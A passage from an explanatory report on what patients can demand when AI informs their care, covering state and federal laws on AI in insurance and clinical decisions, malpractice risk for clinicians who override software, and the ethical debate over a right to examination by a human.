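| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision | A written explanation that names the criteria used |
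| Alabama, SB 63 | October 2026 | Nothing specific, but the decision must reflect the patient's history and circumstances | A yearly declaration to the state about how the insurer uses AI |
| Georgia, SB 544 | January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each denial | Nothing further on denials |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 2027 | A professional decides by independent judgement, not dictated by AI | Insurers tell patients whether AI reviews requests |

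Georgia's wording comes closest to accepting a mere signature, because a doctor who read the software's summary and agreed could claim to have reviewed and approved the denial. Utah requires the doctor to reach an independent judgement, but a patient who suspected the doctor hadn't would need evidence of what the doctor did. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he has seen require a human to sign off on AI decisions without specifying what that means. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the software would help patients prove their case. None of these four laws requires anyone to examine the patient.

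Many insured people are not covered by these laws. Most workers with insurance through a private employer are in "self-insured" plans, in which the employer pays the claims. The federal law ERISA generally exempts these plans from state insurance rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF notes that no federal guidance explains what this means when AI is involved. Patients in these plans can still take many denials to an independent external reviewer.

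### A man whose mole the software cleared

Suppose a man in England has a mole that DERM would label benign, at a trust that uses the software autonomously. Before DERM analyses the photographs, the trust should ask for his explicit consent, which data protection law requires and NICE recommends. He can refuse, and the trust would then have to assess him another way.

Consent must be freely given to be valid. If the trust told him that seeing a dermatologist would take four months longer, he could argue that he had no real choice. The trust could reply that the dermatologists' queue is long for everyone and that it was not punishing him for refusing. A slightly longer wait would probably not invalidate his consent, but a delay that put him at medical risk might.

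If he consents and then doubts the result, he can ask the trust to have a human review the decision. A dermatologist would probably look only at the same photographs. He has no right to have the dermatologist examine the mole or the rest of his skin in person. If the trust refuses, he can complain to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. A quicker option is to return to his GP, who can examine him and refer him again.

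A trust that already has a dermatologist do a second read could refuse a patient's request for another review, because the dermatologist was meaningfully involved in the discharge. The patient would have lost a legal right but already received the review it was meant to secure. He would be worse off only if the dermatologist had barely looked.

In Italy, a doctor would have to make the decision about his mole. In Texas, his doctor would have to tell him about the AI and he could decline it, but he could not make the clinic provide a human review. The federal right to a screening examination would not help him, because it applies in emergency departments and people seldom go to one for a mole.

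### A woman whose rehabilitation payments stop

Suppose the woman with the broken hip in the earlier example has a Medicare Advantage plan, and the insurer decides to stop paying for her nursing home on day 17, as the software predicted. She must receive written notice at least two days before payment ends, but the notice does not have to mention the software.

A patient whose insurer is ending payment for her care can appeal to an independent reviewer under contract with Medicare, and should do so by noon on the day before payment ends. The insurer must then explain in detail why she no longer qualifies, with facts about her case and the Medicare rule it relied on. The reviewer asks for her views, reads her medical records and normally decides within about a day of receiving them.

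Her best argument is the 2024 guidance. If her therapist wrote on day 15 that she still could not climb stairs or get to the toilet alone, and the insurer has no later assessment, a predicted date is not a lawful reason to stop paying. She does not need to prove that the prediction was inaccurate, which matters because she has no clear right to see it.

Neither the insurer's doctor nor the independent reviewer has to visit her. The only people who have examined her are the nursing home's staff, so her case depends heavily on how well they wrote their notes. The deadline is also hard to meet for someone who is ill and alone. If she misses it, she can still appeal, but she may have to pay for her stay in the meantime.

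California's SB 1120 does not help a patient in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. A Californian with a state-regulated plan can insist that a competent clinician decide whether care is medically necessary. Someone in a self-insured employer plan can rely only on ERISA's general standard and external review.

### Rival proposals

Congress has not passed a significant law on AI in healthcare, but several proposals would change what these patients could demand. On 29 October 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would divide oversight of AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. The FDA could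 assess software changes on a rolling basis, and a new payment route would encourage wider use of AI tools.

The draft mainly concerns developers, regulators and payers. The advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom (2026) asked the committee to add equally strong protections for patients. It wants patients to have the right to decline autonomous AI services without a financial penalty or loss of coverage, access to "human-delivered alternatives", and meaningful human review of important medical and coverage decisions.

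This would go beyond informed consent, because somebody would have to provide the alternative. The diabetic woman who refused IDx-DR could then expect an eye test from a person. But the letter does not define a human-delivered alternative, so a specialist who read her photographs remotely might qualify. It also does not specify who would have to provide the service where there are too few specialists.

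Other federal proposals focus on insurers. The Doctors Not AI Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in the House in September, would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess the case independently before denying care as medically unnecessary. Patients would also be told whether AI was involved. Senator Maria Cantwell has outlined a framework that would let people challenge important AI-influenced decisions and get a timely review by a qualified human, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). The framework lists the WISeR pilot as an area of concern.

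The Cicero Institute's model state bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), takes the opposite approach. It would let states license companies to provide care through AI, including services that diagnose, triage and prescribe without a human supervising each case. The institute argues that shortages and long waits already harm patients, and that people will otherwise use unregulated apps. Companies would have to carry malpractice insurance and show that they perform at least as well as humans after a provisional period, normally two years.

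The bill would give patients a right to human review only if a human supervises the service, although the institute's overview describes the bill as preserving that right for patients generally. Patients of a supervised service could request a review, which "may incur additional costs or time". Patients of a fully autonomous service would have to acknowledge that it has no routine human oversight, and would be told that they may seek care from a human elsewhere. The man with the mole could therefore look for a dermatologist himself, but he could not make the company have one check its result.

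During the provisional period, a state could limit a service to certain areas or a certain number of patients. It could not apply those limits to a consenting patient if a doctor says the patient cannot see a suitable human clinician in reasonable time. This could help people who would otherwise get no care, but the patients least able to go elsewhere would also be among the first to use the service.

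Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents health workers, say the bill would weaken patient protections. Delaware took the opposite approach in an April 2026 law that bars licensing any nonhuman entity as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant.

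The American Medical Association published its own framework in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the association accepts that AI may take on clinical functions, but holds that this authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". It uses "licensure" to mean permission for a system to do a defined clinical job, and explicitly excludes a licence to practise medicine. A state following this approach could authorise software to clear moles as benign without creating a new kind of provider. The conditions the state attached would determine whether a patient could still ask for a dermatologist.

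Congress could also remove some existing patient protections. The Trump administration has asked it to replace what it calls "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards, while keeping general consumer protection laws. KFF warns that this could nullify state rules on AI in prior authorization. In November 2026 CMS published a non-binding roadmap that also favours a national standard, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. The roadmap calls for patients to be informed about clinical AI and to consent to it. If Congress adopted only that part and overrode the state laws, a Californian with a state-regulated health plan could lose the right to have a clinician decide, though they would gain a right to be told about the software.

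## The legal position of clinicians who disagree with a model

A right to have a clinician decide is worth little if the clinician is afraid to disagree with the software. Clinicians risk a lawsuit if they follow a wrong output or reject a correct one, and their employer may also discipline them for rejecting a correct one.

### Two ways to be blamed

To win a malpractice suit, a patient must usually show that the clinician caused harm by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done. Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and software estimates her risk of a heart attack.

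| Software's output | Doctor agrees | Doctor disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Orders tests, with little legal risk | Sends her home, and the output becomes evidence against the doctor if she has a heart attack |
| Low risk | Sends her home, and is still responsible if she has a heart attack | Orders tests, with little legal risk |

A doctor who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would test every patient flagged by either the doctor or the software. If each wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 healthy patients, and both flag 40 of the same people, 160 healthy patients will be tested instead of 100. Patients then have to cope with the cost, anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up, as a researcher points out in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

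Advice on treatment creates a different risk, because there is often an accepted treatment to compare it with. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, warns in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that doctors put themselves in jeopardy if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care. According to an older legal analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, doctors may therefore reject unusual advice even when it would be better for the patient.

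Fear of liability may also affect whether doctors consult AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model that predicts doctors will overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. In uncertain cases, where a second opinion could help most, they have a reason to avoid it because rejecting its advice could count against them later.

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a warning from Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, that British doctors could become the "liability sink" for AI's mistakes. In England and Wales, the law that makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness has not covered standalone software, so an injured patient has more reason to sue the doctor.

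### What mock jurors decide

Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits over AI so far, so most of the evidence on how juries would react comes from experiments. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports researchers' warning, based on mock juries, that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarises one such experiment, in which Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

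| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Same, but half of the AI's positive results are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants blamed the radiologist more for rejecting a correct AI result than for making the same mistake without AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, they blamed the radiologist about as much as if there had been no AI. A radiologist therefore has a strong legal reason to act when the AI flags a problem, but no additional reason to question the AI when it finds nothing. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the drop in blame was small enough to be due to chance.

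The same team then tested whether the order of work matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with possible stroke symptoms. AI correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

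When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The patient's injury was the same in both versions. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is closer to 40%. Reading twice may look more careful to a jury, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents missed bleeds.

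Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment on treatment decisions. In it, 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a standard recommendation than for rejecting it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation gave the doctor no protection. Accepting the AI's advice was therefore never the worse choice for these jurors, although under the older legal analysis it would be the worse choice when the advice was unusual.

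All of these participants read a short description and gave their opinions individually, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Many claims also settle before a jury hears them. The experiments include only cases in which the patient was harmed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alarms gives nobody a reason to sue, so jurors see only the override that went wrong. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) suggests that the public tends to assume AI is never wrong. A defence lawyer who can prove the software's false-alarm rate may be able to weaken that assumption.

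### A normal result before a death

A 2023 Alabama Supreme Court judgment shows how a court may divide responsibility between doctors and a software company. FindLaw reproduces the opinion, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. The software compared test results with set protocols, and the opinion does not describe it as machine learning.

Joshua Sampson's father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect. In August 2015 Sampson, who was 29, went to the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville to find out whether he had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

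The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. Clinic staff had tested him in person, and a doctor had reviewed the report. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he had read Sampson's ECG himself and found it normal. But he also said that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, according to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

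A nurse practitioner went through the report with him in September. His mother recalled that he asked whether he was healthy and could get on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle, had fatally disturbed his heart rhythm.

His widow sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial court rejected the whole case without a trial, but the Supreme Court revived parts of it.

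| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Rejected | May continue |
| Isaac Health | May continue | Rejected |
| The two doctors | May continue | Not alleged |

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed mainly because its contract left decisions about patients to the clinic. The court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients to specialists. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and using accurate protocols, but the widow alleged no errors in either and had no evidence of any. Her own cardiology expert said the programme was built for people in their 50s and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old.

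The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors because they had never asked the trial judge to reject it, but it did not find that they had been negligent. The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because there was evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go. The claim against the clinic concerned a sign and brochures in the waiting room, and there was no evidence that he would have left if he had not seen them.

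A software company can therefore have a good defence against a negligence claim if its contract makes doctors responsible for the diagnosis, even if they rely heavily on the software's report. The ruling applies only in Alabama, and a patient with evidence that a model was inaccurate would have a stronger case. The ruling also shows that a company may still face claims over advertising that leads patients to expect more than the product can do.

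### What AB 1979 requires

California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The duty covers AI that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it should apply to triage software. They also may not use AI to perform, on its own, clinical functions reserved for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them.

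The bill was stricter in April, when it required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). By July, according to the Board, the bill instead referred to reasonable steps and to professionals retaining the ability to use their judgement. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

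Suppose a doctor approves 50 software diagnoses in 10 minutes without opening a file. The clinic would have broken the law under the April text, because the decisions rested only on the software. Under the final law, it could argue that the doctor was free to open any file. A patient's lawyer might reply that nobody can exercise judgement in 12 seconds per diagnosis, so a clinic that set that pace had not taken reasonable steps.

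The ban on AI acting alone is clearer when no clinician is involved. It could be a problem for a product like IDx-DR if diagnosing eye disease counts as a function reserved for licensed people. But the law does not entitle a patient to an examination, and a clinician could satisfy it by reviewing the file. The state's licensing boards enforce it against the professionals they regulate. SB 1120 sets separate rules for insurers' decisions.

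### The protections Newsom vetoed

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who used the judgement that AB 1979 preserves. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine* that health workers were in a "double bind" because they were blamed if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it. Some nurses also say they fear being disciplined for overriding a model.

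The bill's two main protections would have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on the software, and let a worker who was punished complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Hospitals opposed this, and the California Hospital Association said the bill would have barred action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. That seems overstated, because the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) noted that an amended version left workers' duty to meet the standard of care intact.

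Newsom objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). These objections have merit, because a hospital that dismissed a nurse who had ignored a sepsis alert could say it was punishing poor care, and the commissioner would have to decide whether ignoring the alert was reasonable. A later bill could leave that question to the nursing board.

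The second protection concerned lawsuits. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by proving a "superseding cause", a later event important enough to break the link between the defendant's mistake and the harm. AB 2575 would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was such an event. Newsom's veto message does not mention this provision, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out, so his view of it is unknown.

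Even with this limit, defendants could still have disputed causation or presented evidence of other people's fault, according to a California Legislature analysis of one version. If a faulty model cleared a patient and a doctor missed the error, the developer could not have avoided all liability by blaming the doctor, but a jury could still have found the doctor 60% at fault. It is also unclear whether the limit would have helped Sampson's widow against HeartWise, because her negligence claim failed over what HeartWise was responsible for in the first place.

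The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the association also wants to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its proposals, hospitals and insurers that require staff to use a product would be responsible for harmful errors, and AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance.

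If a state adopted only the shield for doctors, an injured patient could end up with nobody to sue. The company could argue, as HeartWise did, that the diagnosis was the doctor's job, and the doctor could invoke the new immunity. The association's separate October framework also targets contract terms that pass a vendor's liability on to its customers, as Bruce (2026) explains in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

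### What makes an override real

A hospital can tell its staff they are free to disagree with a model and still make disagreeing almost impossible, most simply by not giving them enough time. If a radiologist reads 60 scans in a shift and a second look at each takes two minutes, the double reading that mock jurors preferred would add two hours. A hospital that bought the software to save time might not allow the extra time.

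Clinicians also need the authority to change the patient's care, which the home-care nurses in Arkansas did not have. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to depart from a sepsis protocol has more influence, but only if a doctor answers quickly.

Clinicians will find it hard to disagree sensibly with a score unless they know what went into it and how often it is wrong. From January 2027, another California law, SB 503, will require developers to give hospitals documentation on a system's training data, performance and foreseeable risks, according to Holland & Knight. A long technical file will not help a nurse on a night shift, so the hospital would have to condense it into something usable, such as a note that seven out of eight alerts are false.

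California has mostly not met the condition that clinicians be protected from punishment. A third law, SB 947, will help staff somewhat from July 2027 by barring employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of software output alone. A hospital could not dismiss a nurse just because a program ranked her as overriding too often, but a manager could still do so with other evidence.

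The framework that the American Medical Association published in October, described by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, a doctor who had 12 seconds and no access to the images would carry less of the blame than the hospital that set the pace. The framework is not binding, and a court would apply its own state's law.

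Hospitals could use the records needed to judge whether overrides help patients to check whether staff feel free to make them. If a sepsis model's alerts are usually false and staff have not overridden one in a year, they are probably not free to. But a patient's lawyer could use the same records against a nurse who overrode a correct alert, and a manager could use them to single out staff who often disagree. Clinicians may not record their disagreements honestly unless the hospital first agrees to limit how it will use the records.

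## The ethical argument over a right to human examination

Protecting clinicians who disagree with software does not give patients a claim to see a clinician. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish asking a hospital not to use AI from asking it for a different service, which requires staff, time and equipment and is harder to justify. A request for a human examination is a request for a service, because it uses an appointment that another patient could have had. Much of the philosophical debate has been about refusing AI, but a hospital could honour a refusal without examining the patient.

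### The case for withdrawing from AI diagnosis

The philosopher Thomas Ploug and the doctor and philosopher Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to insist that physicians do all of their diagnosis and treatment planning. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they explain that this right does not cover all equipment containing AI. A patient could presumably accept a scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images but refuse software that interprets them.

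Their argument starts from the physician's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may not know how much he would mind incontinence until a doctor asks about his daily life. Software that only ranks his treatments by survival skips that question. This is a good reason for him to talk to a doctor, but he could do that after software had diagnosed him. The argument also applies more to treatment than to diagnosis, because his preferences cannot change whether he has cancer, though they can change how small a risk he would want investigated.

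The next premise is that AI can be biased and opaque. A model may be less accurate for some groups, and a patient who cannot find out how it reached a result cannot tell whether they are affected. Temsah and colleagues agree that refusal can be rational for people underrepresented in a model's data. The premise is strong when DERM would assess a mole on a patient with black skin, because there is so little evidence on such patients. It is weaker if the hospital has measured the software's accuracy in many similar patients.

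The last premise is that patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society. For example, someone might fear that doctors will lose their skills and not want to contribute to that. Ploug and Holm see the right to withdraw mainly as protecting citizens as political actors. They limit it to concerns that are rational and meet the standard of "public reason", which roughly means that people with different beliefs could accept them as reasons.

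Iñigo de Miguel Beriain supports the right but rejects this basis for it. In *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), he objects that someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He would base the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, so patients would not have to defend their reasons. But he would let a hospital decline a request if honoring it would oblige a doctor to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care. A crowded hospital could use the last two limits to turn down most requests.

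It is also hard to define what a patient is refusing. A patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, pointed out that nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that professionals normally decide how to process samples, and that it is unclear whether a patient could stop AI from analysing their slides. Temsah and colleagues compare AI to a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing about the trainee, but AI may be built into so many hospital systems that nobody can say exactly where it was used. The Hastings Center's *A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI* warns that opting out may eventually be impossible.

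### Contesting a result and getting a second opinion

Ploug and Holm later concluded that refusing AI protects patients less well than getting a second opinion. Patients who refuse AI avoid its mistakes but cannot correct them, and they lose any benefits it offers. As AI improves, fewer people will be willing to give up those benefits.

Another proposal is a right to contest an AI diagnosis. To use it, a patient would need to know how the system uses data, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the software and the staff. A patient could get this information even if nobody could explain the individual result. Holm (2024), in *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision*, adds that patients may seek an explanation or contest a diagnosis but have no duty to do either.

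Their argument for a right to a second opinion has five premises: people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm; AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate or biased decisions; consent and withdrawal protect people less effectively than a second opinion would; a second opinion is effective against some of this harm; and there are no compelling reasons against the right to one.

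Doctors harm people through mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why AI should be a special case. One reason they give is that a doctor might reconsider if asked again, while a model that isn't being updated gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. They also expect automation bias to make the treating doctor a less independent check on the AI, and think software is worse than a doctor at tailoring the explanation of a diagnosis to a particular patient.

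Ploug and Holm think another AI system could give the second opinion, provided it is independent of the first. Independence may be hard to achieve, because two companies' models could learn from similar photographs and miss the same cancers. Ploug and Holm also argue that patients should have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis that no doctor can explain, if it is likely to be more accurate. Their position is therefore not a general defence of human care. The last premise is the most open to challenge, because they do not settle when an insurer or health service should pay.

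The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025) summarises a commentary by Ploug, Holm and three colleagues. They argue that the EU's AI Act controls the makers and users of medical AI but gives too little weight to individual preferences, long-term effects and patients' part in regulation. They want patients to have the right to an explanation and a second opinion, to give or withdraw consent, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data.

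None of these is a right to be examined. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) also listed a right to "human only" care. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter that would include a right to "meaningful human contact". A sympathetic nurse who could not change the result might satisfy that right. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, goes further and asks for a clinician who can understand the decision, intervene and reverse it.

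### If the human is less accurate

One objection is that a right to human examination could leave patients worse off. MAI-DxO diagnosed prepared cases far more accurately than physicians, and in some studies ophthalmologists missed most cases of diabetic eye disease. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq cites studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding a score, a result Meehl would have expected.

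The best reply is that a human examination can be added to the software's assessment instead of replacing it. In the earlier example, the skin software cleared 3,978 lesions, 30 of which were cancers. If a dermatologist examined all of them and missed 62% of the cancers, the rate at which second readers repeated a miss in the mammogram study, she would still find about 11. She might also send up to 900 people without cancer for further tests, if she cleared harmless lesions at the rate dermatologists did in person in Marsden's 2023 study. The true number would probably be lower, because the software had already classified these lesions as benign.

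Even an examiner who is less accurate than the software can find cancers it missed, though with up to 80 false alarms for each one. The accuracy objection is much stronger against refusing AI, because the patient then has only the less accurate test. The objection also applies if the examiner can cancel the software's warning. A hospital could prevent that by letting the examination add care but not remove it, as the Royal College of Physicians recommends for overrides of its early warning score.

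Another reply is that adults may make choices that are bad for their health. Many respondents to *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, thought patients should be able to reject AI even if doing so was unwise. This argument supports letting patients refuse AI, but it does not oblige anyone to provide an alternative. One respondent wrote that without an equally available option "it's not really a right that can be enacted".

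### Other people's places in the queue

A hypothetical skin clinic sees 100 patients a week, and software sends it 100 newly flagged patients a week. The software clears another 40, four of whom ask for an examination. If the clinic adds no appointments, its waiting list grows by four a week. After a year, the list has 208 more people on it, and everyone waits about two weeks longer. In the earlier example, a flagged lesion had about a 9.5% chance of being cancer and a cleared one 0.75%, so the people who asked would be delaying others at much higher risk.

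A right to be examined need not include priority over other patients. The clinic could see the four patients after those at higher risk, unless one of them reported a new symptom, such as bleeding. But if the clinic is always full, it will never reach them, so the right is worth little without extra appointments.

Clinicians could use some of the time that software saves to do these examinations. The two hospitals that used DERM autonomously discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 patients on its result and saved an estimated 2,851 hours of clinicians' time. If one in 10 of those patients had asked for a 20-minute examination, the examinations would have taken 70 to 87 hours, or about 3% of the time saved. If all of them had asked, the examinations would have taken 25% to 30% of it. These figures leave out the biopsies that would follow, but they suggest that a skin service could offer the right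 if few patients used it. An emergency department whose software saves no time would have to take clinicians away from other patients.

Examining people on request also costs less than running a complete service without AI alongside the normal one. Temsah and colleagues doubt that hospitals have a duty to run such a parallel service, but they want staff to respect a patient's refusal of AI where doing so is safe and feasible.

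### Who would use the right

Huq predicts that whether people appeal against a machine's decision will depend more on their wealth, knowledge and social class than on whether the decision was wrong. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the human attention that elites can get while everyone else deals with automated systems. Yu makes a similar point about medical AI, arguing that the patients who would benefit most from formal rights are the least able to use them.

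The effect could be large. Suppose a service discharges 10,000 patients from a rich area and 10,000 from a poor one, and misses 80 cancers in each group. Suppose also that 20% of the richer patients and 5% of the poorer ones ask for an examination, and that the examinations detect half of the cancers present. Doctors would then find eight of the missed cancers in the rich area and two in the poor one.

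Removing the right would not help the poorer group, though, unless richer patients' requests were taking up the poorer group's appointments. Two people would lose an earlier diagnosis, and richer patients could still pay a private dermatologist. The hospital would do better to contact everyone it has discharged, ask whether the lesion has changed, and offer an examination to anyone who says yes. It could also examine some groups without being asked, such as patients for whom the software's accuracy is poorly known. This would cost more than waiting for requests, but access would depend less on patients' confidence.

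### Biased and opaque humans

Human judgement is also biased and hard to inspect. Nurses under-triaged Black patients more often than White ones, and a doctor refused Beverly Schechtman pain relief because she had been abused as a child. Huq doubts that a human's decision is any easier to understand than a machine's. He adds that facing an official can be humiliating, so a machine may sometimes protect dignity better. For example, a patient with a genital lesion might much prefer sending a photograph to being examined in person.

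Ploug and Holm reply that a doctor can give reasons and answer questions about them. A doctor's stated reason may not be the real one, but the patient can at least dispute it.

A stronger reply is that shared software can repeat the same mistake in many places. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out that people make varied mistakes, so a job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may impress another. If all the employers use the same software, the applicant may fail everywhere. Similarly, a misleading opioid risk score may follow a patient to every hospital in the state. This is a good reason to let the patient see a doctor who does not already know the score, although it does not show that any single doctor is fairer than the software, and doctors can share prejudices too.

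Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and they reject the claim that machines must be better because humans are so flawed. Those considerations matter little for classifying a mole, but more for deciding whether a frightened woman who lives alone can manage at home.

### Huq's alternative: a better machine

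Huq writes about government decisions, such as who gets welfare or bail. He finds no general justification for a right to a human decision in accuracy, people's interest in taking part, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, or wider effects on society.

Huq's test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that her treatment is troubling, but argues that people whom the system had correctly refused would also appeal, and that a human reviewer would wrongly believe some of them. He would rather improve the system for everybody. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's normal standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better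 Decision* summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

If a patient told a hospital that a score had missed something, under Huq's approach the hospital would check whether the software often missed it. Suppose a triage model ignores recent travel and therefore underrates how urgently people with malaria need care. Adding a question about travel would help later patients, including those who would never have complained, but it would not help the patient with a fever who is in the waiting room now.

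Huq's argument is also weaker in medicine than in the cases he discusses. He points out that new facts often cannot affect a welfare decision, because the law lists the facts that count. Medicine has no such list, so bleeding from a mole matters even if the form has no question about it. A mistaken appeal also usually does less harm in medicine. A judge who overturns a correct refusal of bail may free someone who then commits a violent crime, while a doctor who examines a healthy person has usually wasted an appointment.

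He also excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks are unsuitable for machines. How low a risk of cancer must be to justify sending someone home is partly an ethical question. In 2020 he saw no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. The experiments described earlier now provide it, but they do not count only against him, because they also show that a human reviewer may simply repeat the machine's mistake. His argument is therefore more convincing against a second look at the same file than against an examination that could produce new facts.

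Better software and individual rights are compatible. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose a right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of the systems that make them. Complaints can also help improve the software, since a hospital that received 30 about malaria would know what to fix.

A right may also not need the kind of general justification Huq looks for. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The surveys described earlier do not show whether a right to be examined by a human has broad political support.

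### The right to be an exception

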